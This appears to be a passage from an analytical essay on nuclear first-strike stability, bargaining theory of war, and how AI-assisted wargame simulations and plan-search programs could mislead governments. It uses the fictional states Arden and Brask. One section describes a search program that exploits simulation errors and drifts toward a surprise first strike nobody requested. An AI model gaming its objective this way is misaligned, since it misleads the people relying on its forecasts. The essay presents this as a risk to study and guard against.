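An attacker may still accept that loss to avoid a worse one. Suppose that each surviving missile would destroy a tenth of whatever the attacker still has, and that being struck first would destroy everything, a loss of 100. If each shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, F, the expected loss from striking first, is about 33; at 90 per cent, it is about 10. The threshold, meaning the probability of being attacked above which striking first brings the smaller expected loss, therefore falls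 from roughly 0.33 to 0.1. No government would choose losing a tenth of its country over peace, but one that believed it had a one-in-five chance of losing everything might choose that loss over waiting.

The figures in the table are also correct only if one warhead's errors are independent of the other's, which may not be true of real weapons. If the attacker has the wrong coordinates for a launcher, both warheads will miss it. If errors always affect both shots, a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher with each shot leaves ten launchers intact, as many as if the attacker had fired only once at each.

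A single error can also affect the whole attack. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a faulty fuse design makes every warhead fail, and that otherwise every warhead works. Each warhead still has a 90 per cent chance of working, but the attack now has a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 10 per cent chance of destroying none. Complete success is more likely than the 37 per cent in the table, but complete failure is also more likely than it would be if warheads failed independently. If a simulation draws a separate random error for each warhead, running it thousands of times won't reveal this risk and will only make the estimate look more precise.

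The same arithmetic explains some odd results in arms control. If both sides cut their forces from 1,000 launchers to 100, and an attacker can still fire two shots at each launcher, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, the number that survive falls from 40 to four. Schelling warned that considering surprise attack could reverse the usual answers about disarmament, and gave a limit on missile numbers as an example.

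The number of warheads on each missile also matters. To aim two warheads at each of 100 launchers, an attacker needs 200 missiles if each carries one warhead, but only 20 if each carries ten. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), this kind of concern led the United States, in its 2010 nuclear review, to favour fewer warheads on its land-based missiles.

### The first-strike stability index

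Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general working at RAND, turned these comparisons into a way of judging whole nuclear arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. It defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. This differs slightly from crisis stability, which depends on whether either side would actually gain by striking first. Two states with perfectly safe forces would lack first-strike stability if each wrongly believed that the other had found a way to destroy its forces.

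Kent and colleagues found no great instability between the American and Soviet forces of the time. They also found that reducing the number of weapons alone did little to improve stability and might make it worse, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more.

RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, which Kent and David Thaler wrote in 1989, developed the method further by condensing the comparison of F and S into a single stability index. A simple index of this kind multiplies the two sides' ratios of F to S, and a value of 1 means that it makes no difference who goes first. Arden and Brask begin at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Once Brask knows of Arden's new plan, the index falls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If both sides put well-protected missiles on submarines and their ratios rise to 0.95, the index rises to about 0.9.

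The index doesn't show how temptation is divided between the two governments. Ratios of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same index as two ratios of 0.3, although one strongly tempted government is a different problem from two moderately tempted ones. The index also omits q, the fear that would make either government act. Two close allies that parked all their bombers in the open would score very badly, even though neither had reason to fear an attack by the other.

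The method is more helpful for comparing weapons, and it helps to explain why missile defences can be dangerous. A defence that can stop five missiles does little against an attack by 100, but if a first strike leaves the enemy only four, it could stop them all. It therefore reduces F much more than S. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide defences against the other superpower would generally erode stability. They thought a limited shield against accidental launches or smaller nuclear powers might be safe, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large.

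Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* describes an earlier study in which he spent most of a year analysing every way to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from missile defences to fallout shelters. He concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of them with a larger attack, which would cost less than the defence. The finding helped to move American policy towards protecting the forces that would retaliate.

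Carl Builder, another RAND analyst, disagreed with the widespread view that weapons for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces are inherently destabilising. Builder (1978), in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, argued that the United States needed a credible option to use nuclear weapons first because its conventional forces were weaker than the Soviet Union's. A Soviet leader who believed in that option might not invade Western Europe. Lowering America's F could therefore deter a conventional war, but it would also give Soviet leaders more reason to fear an attack in every later crisis. Ellsberg had already rejected a similar argument by the strategist Herman Kahn. An exchange model can't resolve this disagreement because it can't show whether a planned invasion or a panicked first strike is the greater danger.

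All of these methods also assume that leaders compare costs. Paul Davis, who directed RAND's automated wargame in the 1980s, doubted that they would. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he suggested that leaders would be more likely to strike first out of desperation and fatalism. In the formula, a fatalistic leader has a q close to 1, and only a ratio close to 1 would restrain that leader. Governments therefore have reason to want a much larger margin of safety than the ordinary calculation requires.

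### Could AI find the retaliatory forces?

Missile silos don't move, and satellites located most of them long ago. A state that fears losing its silos can put missiles on submarines or large trucks. The main worry about AI and nuclear deterrence is that AI could make these weapons easy to find. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make it practical to build and deploy systems that locate the submarines and trucks, and could also make missiles more accurate.

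AI could plausibly make hidden weapons easier to find. A mobile launcher may hide from one satellite that passes twice a day, but hiding is harder when hundreds of satellites watch the same roads and software tracks every large vehicle for weeks. AI can combine more radar images, radio signals and photographs than any team of analysts could examine. At sea, it might detect patterns in noisy data from many sensors that a person listening to one of them would miss.

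Finding only some of the forces isn't enough, however, because a single surviving submarine can carry sixteen or more missiles. If a country keeps five missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all five is only 59 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker needs a 99 per cent chance against each submarine. It also has to hit them all at about the same time, before any captain learns that the war has begun.

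On land, the attacker must distinguish a few launchers from many ordinary vehicles. If there were 50 launchers among 5,000 similar lorries, a program that recognised 98 per cent of the launchers and mistook 2 per cent of the lorries for launchers would report 49 launchers and 100 lorries. About two-thirds of its targets would be wrong, and it would miss one launcher. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can also move 20 kilometres in the half-hour or so that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Longer surveillance would reduce the errors, and faster or steerable weapons would give launchers less time to escape.

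The defender can also use AI to predict when satellites will pass, choose routes that confuse the tracking software and build decoys that resemble launchers to the sensors. The attacker trains its software on peacetime behaviour, which the defender can change on the day a crisis begins. These tricks would tend to cause correlated errors, since a decoy that fools the software once will probably fool it everywhere. The attacker cannot test the complete system before a war.

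These difficulties make a disarming strike against a large and varied nuclear arsenal unlikely to become a safe choice, even with much better AI. Countries with small arsenals are more vulnerable. If each shot has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, the attack that has a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers in a large arsenal has a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten in a small one. If a country with a small arsenal has no submarines at sea, one improvement in an attacker's tracking could remove most of its ability to retaliate.

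A government may also be unable to tell whether its forces are still hidden. An attacker that had learned to track submarines would keep that secret, because the other side could respond with quieter engines or new patrol routes. A government might therefore fear a breakthrough that hasn't happened. It could then keep its missiles ready to launch on the first warning, or let junior commanders fire them if they lost contact with the capital. Either step would protect the threat of retaliation but increase the danger of an accident. Fear of AI tracking could cause some of the harm expected from the tracking itself, even if submarines remain hard to find.

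### Wars without assured retaliation

Assured retaliation helps nuclear deterrence hold even when forecasts of a battle are wrong. In the island crisis, Arden values Tern Island at 100 and expects to lose 40 by fighting. Suppose that Brask has nuclear submarines and that Arden would lose 10,000 if Brask retaliated. Even if Arden were certain of taking the island, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below 60 / 10,000, or 0.6 per cent. Arden's planners could misjudge their chance of winning the battle by 20 or 30 percentage points without changing the decision. The attack would become attractive only if they convinced their government that Brask would almost certainly be unable or unwilling to retaliate.

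If Brask has no nuclear weapons, the attack is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 40 per cent. Arden's earlier estimate of 30 per cent is below that threshold and the search program's estimate of 60 per cent is above it, so an error in the estimate could start this war, even though the same error would be harmless between nuclear powers.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence was possible but not automatic, and that forces based close to the enemy faced especially severe problems. A country with hundreds of bombers can still lack a second-strike capability if they are all on a few airfields.

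Conventional forces often have that problem, as Brask's fighters do. The line between conventional and nuclear forces is also less clear than it was. Andrew Krepinevich, in an assessment of strategic forces for the Hudson Institute, says long-range precision weapons can now do some jobs that once required nuclear ones. A state could attack missile silos or command centres without using a nuclear weapon, and might think this made nuclear retaliation less likely.

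Conventional first strikes also have limits, which a short simulation can miss. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 sank or damaged eight American battleships, but it missed the aircraft carriers, which were at sea, and left the United States with the factories to build a much larger fleet. In the formula, Japan's F included nearly four years of war. A simulation that ends after the first month will underestimate F for any war that continues.

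Cyber weapons create a different kind of pressure. Suppose Arden has secretly gained access to the computers that control Brask's air defences. Arden can't reveal this to deter Brask, because Brask would fix the vulnerability. Arden may also lose access at any time through a routine software update, which is a reason to use it early in a crisis. But the effects of cyberattacks are hard to predict. Brask may restore its computers within days, and if Arden had planned on a longer failure, its forces would then face working air defences.

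Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a state can't hide them as it hides submarines. If an army depends on a few large satellites for communications and targeting, its rival has a strong motive to destroy them in the first hour. Spreading the work among hundreds of small satellites reduces that motive, as dispersing Brask's fighters does. In both space and cyberspace, the ratio F/S may be low while S is bearable. A state that loses its satellites still has its cities, so its government might survive a mistaken decision to wait. The danger is greater if the same satellites provide warning of a nuclear attack, because their owner may think that blinding them is the start of one.

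Strategists use the term "stability-instability paradox" for the idea that if two states are sure neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer about starting a smaller, conventional one. India and Pakistan fought over the mountains near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. *The Indo-Pacific Stability-Instability Paradox* applies the idea to China and recommends that the United States formally acknowledge that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, but refuse to promise not to use its own first. Because of that refusal, a conventional attack on an American ally would still carry some nuclear risk.

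The paradox implies that AI simulation could have its greatest influence on limited wars between nuclear powers. Leaders who thought a nuclear exchange was impossible would have less reason to distrust a favourable forecast of a short campaign. But Schelling describes the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a state may fall while trying not to. A limited war can grow because of a misunderstanding, a false alarm or a commander who loses contact with the capital.

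Even a small risk of this kind can outweigh the gain from a good plan. The search program's plan makes the attack on the island worth 20. If nuclear war is worth −10,000 to Arden, a 1 per cent chance that the fighting leads to one subtracts 100 and makes the attack worth −80. The attack is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.2 per cent. There is no record of past nuclear wars from which to estimate the chance, and a campaign simulation that stops when the island falls sets it to zero.

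## Could better forecasts of a war prevent it?

If an error in a forecast can start a war over Tern Island, a better forecast should be able to prevent one. The best-known argument for this comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, quote his view that war usually follows a crisis in which the two sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Each expects to do well by fighting, so each asks for more than the other will give. Some scholars who study how wars end add that states keep fighting until their estimates agree. If so, a simulation that both governments trusted could bring their estimates into agreement without a war.

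### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon put the problem in a form that can be calculated. Suppose Arden and Brask are dividing the fishing grounds around Tern Island, which are worth 1 in total, and a war would give all of them to the winner. Arden wins with probability p, and the war brings losses of a to Arden and b to Brask. Fighting is worth p − a to Arden on average, so Arden will accept any larger share. Fighting is worth 1 − p − b to Brask, so Brask can let Arden have anything up to p + b. Both governments prefer any division that gives Arden between p − a and p + b to a war. This bargaining range has a width of a + b, so it exists whenever war brings losses.

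Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, concluded that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would both prefer to fighting. One reason he gave for why they sometimes fail to reach one is that states have an incentive to misrepresent what they know about their own strength. Another is that a state that is growing stronger may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

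The range depends on the two governments agreeing about p. Suppose Arden puts its chance of winning at 0.7, Brask puts Arden's chance at 0.4, and each expects war to cost it 0.1. Arden demands at least 0.6 of the fishing grounds and Brask offers at most 0.5, so no division is acceptable to both. This is called mutual optimism, because the two governments' estimates of their own chances, 70 and 60 per cent, add up to more than 100. If both then accept a simulation that gives Arden a 55 per cent chance, any division that gives Arden between 0.45 and 0.65 becomes acceptable to both.

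There is still a deal both governments would accept unless the gap between their estimates is larger than their combined losses from a war, 0.2 in this case. A simulation they both believe can therefore make a deal possible even if it is wrong. If it gave Arden a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could agree on any share for Arden from 0.8 upwards. If the true figure were 0.55, Brask would be giving away much more than it needed to, and might want it back when it found out.

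A forecast can also make a deal harder to reach by lowering the costs each side expects. If a simulation convinced both governments that the war would be short and would cost each of them only 0.02, a gap of 0.05 between their estimates would rule out a deal. A private forecast can do harm even if it is accurate. Suppose Arden puts its chance of winning at 0.55 and Brask puts Arden's chance at 0.45. With costs of 0.1 each, they could settle on any share for Arden from 0.45 to 0.55. Arden then runs a simulation that correctly gives it a 0.7 chance, and raises its minimum demand to 0.6. Brask, which has not seen the result, still offers at most 0.55, so no deal is possible.

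### Can two rational governments both expect to win?

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay doubt that mutual optimism can cause a war between rational governments, and they use a dice game to explain why. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and both players pay a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

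Alice might think a four is good enough to play, because it beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob can reason the same way, so he too will play only if he has at least a four. If he agrees to play, Alice's four can tie at best. She should therefore refuse with a four, and so should he. But then a five can only tie or lose, so they should both refuse with a five too. Only sixes remain, and two sixes always tie, which isn't worth the fee, so neither of them ever plays.

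The general proof averages over all the situations in which Arden and Brask go to war. In each one, Arden must expect its chance of winning, minus its losses from fighting, to be at least as good as its share in a settlement, so the same must hold for Arden's average. It must also hold for Brask's. When the two averages are added together, the chances of winning sum to 1 and so do the shares in a settlement, so 1 minus the combined losses from fighting would have to be at least 1, which is impossible if fighting causes any losses.

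The result implies that a government should treat its rival's willingness to fight as evidence about its own chances of winning. If Arden's simulation gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning and Brask is still ready to fight, Arden should ask what Brask knows that the simulation left out. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to leaders who ignore bad news, but they also identify kinds of faulty reasoning that would allow a war caused by mutual optimism.

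But Fey and Ramsay's assumptions are demanding. In their model, war happens only if both sides choose to fight, and either can have a settlement instead. Both start with the same beliefs about which situations are likely, and both know when war is about to begin. The model also excludes any advantage from a surprise attack. Arden's search program found its best plan by looking for that kind of advantage, so the proof offers little reassurance about first strikes.

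### The gamble on a low offer

Slantchev and Tarar replied that a state cannot impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They showed what would happen if it could by changing a standard bargaining game so that the state satisfied with the current division could always reopen talks after a refusal. That state never conceded anything, because its opponent could not fight without its consent.

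In the standard game, one side makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose Brask makes the offer and doesn't know whether Arden is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. Each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the fishing grounds by fighting, so a strong Arden will accept 0.6 of them and a weak one will accept 0.3. If Brask offers 0.6, it avoids war and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when Arden is weak, but when Arden is strong it gets a war, which is worth 0.2 to Brask. If Brask thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Arden is strong, the low offer is worth (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.5 on average. That is more than 0.4, so Brask makes the low offer and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

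Neither side in this example has made a mistake. Brask knows the odds and prefers the gamble whenever it thinks the chance that Arden is strong is below 60 per cent. Slantchev and Tarar call Brask optimistic when its estimate is below 60 per cent, and Arden optimistic when Arden is strong. By those definitions, war happens only when both are optimistic.

If Brask could learn for certain from a simulation whether Arden was strong, it could make the right offer each time and the danger would disappear. A better but imperfect forecast could increase the danger. Suppose Brask initially thinks Arden is 70 per cent likely to be strong, so it makes the generous offer and there is no war. It then acquires a simulation that lowers this figure to 50 per cent half the time and raises it to 90 per cent the other half, with both readings perfectly calibrated. After the lower reading, the low offer is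 worth 0.45, so Brask makes that offer, and in half of those cases Arden is strong and fights. The risk of war has risen from zero to 25 per cent, although Brask knows more.

### Informing only one government

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that only one government in Slantchev and Tarar's game has private information, so at most one can be optimistic. They compared the mutual-optimism theory to seeing a light on in an office with two students in it and concluding that it takes two students to turn on a light. A lit office with only one student in it would show that one is enough.

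*Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2016) adds a further objection. Slantchev and Tarar had set the threshold for optimism at the point where Brask starts to make risky offers, which makes the link between optimism and war true by definition. Once Brask is making risky offers, more optimism means a lower risk of war. If Brask sees only a 10 per cent chance that Arden is strong, the risk of war is 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the example above. Fey and Ramsay also showed that the link between mutual optimism and war no longer holds exactly if the side making the offer has even a little private information of its own.

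*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) drops Fey and Ramsay's original assumption that both sides must agree to fight. If either side can start a war alone, there is some risk of war whenever one government expects to gain by fighting, and war is possible even if neither expects to gain.

In one of their examples, two countries can either keep an equal division, worth 0.5 to each, or fight. Each has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden weakness. A sound country, meaning one without the weakness, has a 65 per cent chance of beating a weak one, and otherwise the odds are even. If fighting costs 0.1, a sound country expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from war, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from peace. But suppose it expects every sound rival to attack. Its own decision then matters only if the rival holds back, and only a weak rival would do that. Attacking a weak rival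 is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, which is more than 0.5, so it attacks. War therefore breaks out eight times in nine, whenever at least one country is sound, although neither government expected to gain from it at the outset. The same game also has a peaceful outcome, in which both countries wait because each expects the other to wait. Schelling's householder and burglar have a similar problem.

The most worrying result for AI simulation is Fey and Ramsay's finding that war must follow if both governments expect to gain by fighting and only one of them then learns the full truth, as it would from a perfect forecast. Suppose Arden learns the truth and Brask doesn't. If the truth favours Arden, Arden attacks. If it doesn't, Arden holds back, but Brask already expected a war to go well and can read Arden's restraint as confirmation, so Brask attacks.

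This result depends on the two governments being unable to change the terms of peace. If Arden could use its forecast to offer Brask a better deal, Brask might accept it instead of fighting. But in a fast crisis Arden may not have time, and it may struggle to persuade Brask that the offer is as good as the forecast implies.

### Knowing what the prize is worth

A simulation can also help a government work out how much it stands to gain from winning. Arden may have a good idea of its chance of taking Tern Island but little idea of what the island would be worth after years of paying for a garrison. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study what happens when governments understand their own stakes better. In their model, two sides escalate until one gives way or a disaster occurs that neither controls. The side that gives way gets 1, the winner gets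 1 plus what the prize is worth to it, and a disaster leaves both with nothing.

Each side has a private estimate of what the prize is worth to it. If the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and neither side knows more than that, both assume 5, and the chance that the crisis ends before a disaster is 28.6 per cent. If each learns its own value exactly, that chance rises to 53.3 per cent. The average value is the same in both cases, but the crisis ends as soon as one side gives way, and the lower of two values drawn at random from that range averages only about 3.3. A side that learns it has little to gain gives way early, which outweighs the extra stubbornness of a side that learns it has a lot to gain.

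The improvement is smaller when less is at stake. If the prize is worth between 0 and 1, full information raises the chance of peace from 80 to 87.3 per cent. Making the prize more valuable lowers the chance of peace, because both sides hold out for longer.

Informing only one side has less reliable effects. If both sides start with equally good information, a small improvement for one raises the chance of peace by about half as much as the same improvement for both. If they start with unequal information, improving it for only one can lower that chance. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, one side knows exactly what the prize is worth to it and the other knows almost nothing about its own stake. The less informed side gives way so quickly that peace is nearly certain. Giving that side somewhat better information makes a disaster more likely.

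The model supports a narrower claim than Blainey's. Its information concerns what each side would gain by prevailing, not who would win a war. The two sides' values are independent, so neither learns anything about the other, and Sorokin and Winter state that this is not the familiar argument for transparency. The model also assumes that neither side can offer to divide the prize and that no new information arrives during the crisis. The result is mathematical and uses no data from real crises. It gives Arden a reason to simulate the occupation of the island as well as the landing, and each government a reason to want the other to do the same.

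Some familiar safety measures may also do less than expected. In the model, if a hotline or a better warning system makes each step of a crisis less likely to end in disaster, both sides respond by taking more steps, and the overall chance of peace stays the same. Such measures could still help in ways the model leaves out, for instance by making a disaster less destructive.

### Evidence from spy satellites

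No country has shared a trusted AI forecast of a war with its rival, so the closest historical evidence comes from other technologies that made military facts easier to see. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) combined new data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with records of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. States with satellites were significantly less likely to become involved in disputes with high casualties, according to a summary in *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a blog post from a research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute.

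Early and Gartzke's explanation, in an article for the Lowy Institute, is that satellites make surprise attacks harder, so most countries are less able to invade others successfully. This is closer to deterrence by denial than to Blainey's idea that states avoid war when they agree about their relative strength. If a satellite photographs Arden's ships as they load, Brask has time to disperse its fighters, whether or not the two governments agree about who would win.

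The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Few states had reconnaissance satellites before 2010, and several of them also had nuclear weapons, large armed forces or powerful allies, any of which could have kept them out of serious wars. With so few countries, it is hard to adjust fully for these differences using statistical methods. Early and Gartzke also point out that a new technology may mainly change the bargains states make, in which case a record of disputes would miss much of its effect.

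When a satellite photograph shows forty ships in a harbour, both governments can count them. But a simulation of what those ships would achieve depends on assumptions about missiles, weather and morale, and a government that dislikes the result can dispute any of them.

Observation did not prevent the war in Ukraine. Satellites recorded the Russian build-up for months before the invasion of February 2022, and the United States publicly warned of an attack, but Russia invaded anyway. Gartzke and Early write that surveillance from space helped Ukrainian soldiers defend themselves by letting them see where Russia was preparing to strike. Many Western officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so a forecast that Moscow and Washington agreed on would probably have overestimated Russia's chances. Ukraine's government disagreed with that expectation and fought.

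### Bluffs and secrets

In the bargaining model, a shared forecast looks valuable to both sides, but each has a reason to corrupt it. In the game of offers, a weak Arden gets 0.3 of the fishing grounds if Brask knows it is weak and 0.6 if Brask believes it is strong, so it gains by bluffing. If the two governments built a simulation together, a weak Arden would have the same reason to enter a strong Arden's figures for missile accuracy and pilot training. Brask would expect this and discount the result. Inspectors could count the missiles, but would find it harder to check how accurate they are or how well their crews perform under fire.

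A strong state may be unable to prove its strength even if it wants to. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies calls military assets that depend on secrecy to work "clandestine capabilities". Arden's hidden access to Brask's air-defence computers is one example. Suppose it raises Arden's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, Arden now expects 0.6 from war, while Brask, unaware of the access, offers at most 0.5. If Arden disclosed the access in a shared model, its chance of winning would soon fall back to 0.4, so it does better by keeping quiet and going to war.

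There is some evidence that this happens. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied secret alliances, which give a state more help in a war than its opponent expects. According to the Chicago Policy Review's summary of their 2016 study, bargaining can fail when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent anticipates. The summary says they concluded that the resulting mutual optimism is a significant factor in conflict.

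States do sometimes reveal such capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a trade-off in long peacetime competitions between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it will work in a war. They find that states are more likely to reveal it if they could duplicate it and the rival may not be able to counter it. A new class of very quiet submarine might meet both conditions, but Arden's access to Brask's computers wouldn't meet either of them.

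An AI-generated plan can itself be a clandestine capability. If Arden shows Brask the simulation behind its 60 per cent estimate, Brask will move its fighters. A defender has less to lose by sharing, so Brask might be happy to show Arden a simulation in which dispersed fighters sink the invasion fleet. Governments may therefore mostly reveal forecasts that discourage attack and keep secret those that encourage it. Rivals would learn to allow for this, and would wonder what a government that revealed nothing had found.

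*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* gives a related reason for doubt. The easier a state is to predict, the more reason it has to make itself unpredictable. The post cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which governments that begin with no military secrets choose to create some, for example by varying how much they arm and hiding their budgets. Similarly, a state that expects its rival's AI to predict its patrol routes can choose them at random. The post suggests that better prediction might therefore reduce wars between great powers and small ones, because small powers are less able to hide, but do little about the information that two great powers keep from each other.

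That is more hopeful about one-sided knowledge than Fey and Ramsay's result, in which informing only one government can guarantee a war. The difference comes largely from bargaining. A great power that knows what a small state can do may be able to make an offer the small state will accept. If it can't or doesn't make such an offer, it may learn from its better forecast only that an attack would succeed.

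Governments might also refuse to trust the same system. The post compares rival national forecasts to the Covid-19 models that became politicised, and adds that opaque models are easier to politicise. American and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept forecasts of a war over Taiwan from each other's models. If each country trained its own system on its own exercises and intelligence, better technology could make each government more confident in its own forecast without bringing the two forecasts closer together. Proposals for joint simulation have to overcome this distrust as well as the incentive to lie.

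### Simulating resolve

Even a perfect, shared forecast of the fighting would leave out how much each government is willing to suffer. The bargaining model includes this willingness in the costs, a and b. A government that cares strongly about the fishing grounds, or whose public will tolerate heavy casualties, has a low cost relative to the prize. Satellites cannot observe this willingness, and the leaders themselves may not know it until the casualties begin.

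Suppose Arden and Brask agree that Arden has a 55 per cent chance of winning. War would cost Brask 0.1 of the value of the fishing grounds. It would cost Arden 0.05 if Arden is resolute and 0.25 if it is not, and only Arden knows which. A resolute Arden will accept as little as 0.5 of the grounds, and an irresolute one as little as 0.3. If Brask offers 0.5, it has peace and keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.3, an irresolute Arden accepts and Brask keeps 0.7, but a resolute Arden fights, and war is worth 0.35 to Brask. When the chance that Arden is resolute is 40 per cent, the low offer is worth (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.35) = 0.56 to Brask. That is more than 0.5, so Brask makes the low offer. The risk of war is again 40 per cent, although the two governments agree on the odds of victory.

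An AI player could act out a leader's resolve, but this wouldn't measure how resolved the leader actually is. If an analyst tells a language model playing Brask's president never to surrender the island, the simulated president will hold out for longer, and the result will reflect the analyst's own assumption.

It is also unclear whose costs the simulation should count. A reader who commented on *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* objected that leaders sometimes benefit from a war even if their country loses it. A dictator who fears an uprising might start a war despite an accurate forecast of defeat, because the war could unite the public and help him consolidate power even if he lost.

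Governments have usually shown their resolve by doing things they would avoid if they were bluffing, such as mobilising reservists or sending warships into contested waters. Slantchev and Tarar note that such a signal is generally informative only if it creates a real risk of war. Arden can simulate fighting to its last ship without risking any ships, so Brask would learn very little about Arden's resolve from seeing the simulation.

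## How could simulation make a first strike look winnable?

Arden's simulations can change what its own government thinks it can win, even if Brask learns little from them about Arden's resolve. The search program found a plan that opens with missiles on Brask's fighter base and takes Tern Island in 60 per cent of runs. The base may be a weak point that nobody had noticed, or the result may come from a mistake in the simulation. Arden's cabinet can't tell which from the report, and it might attack in either case.

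If the weakness in Brask's forces is real, a more accurate simulation makes an attack by Arden more likely, and the temptation lasts until Brask changes its forces. If the weakness is an error in the simulation, Arden would be starting a war it would probably lose, and better testing of the simulation could prevent that.

Wargames have helped armies prepare surprise attacks. In February 1940 German commanders gamed an armoured attack through the wooded Ardennes, a route that French planners thought too slow for a major offensive. In May the real attack reached the Channel in ten days. The game was accurate and it helped the attacker, so accuracy alone does not make simulation safe.

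### How a search program finds a first strike

A military staff usually has time to compare only a handful of plans. A search program treats a plan as a list of settings, such as the hour of the first missile launch, the targets and the landing beach. Eight decisions with six options each give about 1.7 million plans. The program might start with a few hundred random plans, run each through the simulation and discard those with low scores. It then makes altered copies of the rest, for example by moving the missile strike from the second day to the first hour, and tests those. After many rounds, most of the surviving plans share whatever features raised the score.

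A program rewarded for winning can arrive at a first strike without anyone asking for one. If Brask's fighters are easier to destroy on the ground than in the air, plans that hit the base early will score better, and each round will tend to move the strike earlier. The program exploits errors in the simulation as readily as weaknesses in the enemy, so the same thing will happen if Arden's analyst entered twelve hours for Brask to disperse its fighters when it really needs two.

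Such errors are easy to make. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times*, Chretien (2026) describes turning a board game about military supply into a computer simulation, with an AI system helping to write the code. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines, although real convoys can't drive straight through mountains. Chretien, a retired US Army officer, was checking for implausible behaviour and corrected the error. A search program running on the first version could have chosen to send its army over the mountains, because the simulation made that route look shorter than it was.

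### The best of ten thousand plans

The plan that scores best in a simulation tends to look better than it is, even if the simulation is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for any decision in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and a plan is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high.

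As an illustration, suppose that every plan Arden could try truly has a 50 per cent chance of success. The simulation's error for each plan has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 40 and 60 per cent. The errors are independent, meaning that an overestimate for one plan says nothing about the next. The best of ten plans will then score about 65 per cent on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the calculation, in which the highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. Extending the same arithmetic to larger searches gives these scores:

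| Plans compared | Average score of the best plan | Its true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 50% |

The search has raised the score by 38 points without finding a better plan, so a government with faster computers would get a more encouraging report about the same war.

The effect is smaller when some plans really are better than others, because the best plan is then more likely to come top. Suppose three plans have true chances of success of 40, 50 and 60 per cent, with the same 10-point errors. The best plan scores highest 73 per cent of the time, and the top score is still 5.4 points too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* implied only 2.2 points, because the simulation behind its published numbers contained an error, as Smith and Winkler (2007) explained in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

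*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the curse inflates the top plan's estimate but does not necessarily make picking that plan a bad decision. A company that must choose one of ten suppliers can still go with the highest estimate, because it remains the best guess. But Arden can also choose not to attack, which is better whenever an attack's chance of success is below 40 per cent. If every plan truly has a 30 per cent chance, the best of ten will score about 45 per cent, and a war worth −10 will look as if it is worth +5.

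### Correcting the score

Some of the exaggeration is easy to remove. Arden's program runs each plan 200 times, which leaves a random error of about 3.5 points in a score near 50 per cent. If 5,000 plans were equally good, luck alone would put the top-scoring plan about 13 points too high. The planners can remove nearly all of that error by running that plan another 20,000 times with fresh random numbers and using only the new result.

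Fresh runs don't help if the simulation itself misjudges a plan, for instance by assuming that one type of missile penetrates concrete better than it does. Smith and Winkler's correction for errors of this kind is to shrink each score towards the average that the analyst expected before seeing any results. How far to shrink depends on whether the scores differ mainly because the plans differ or because the simulation makes mistakes. The fraction of the gap to keep is

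real variance / (real variance + error variance),

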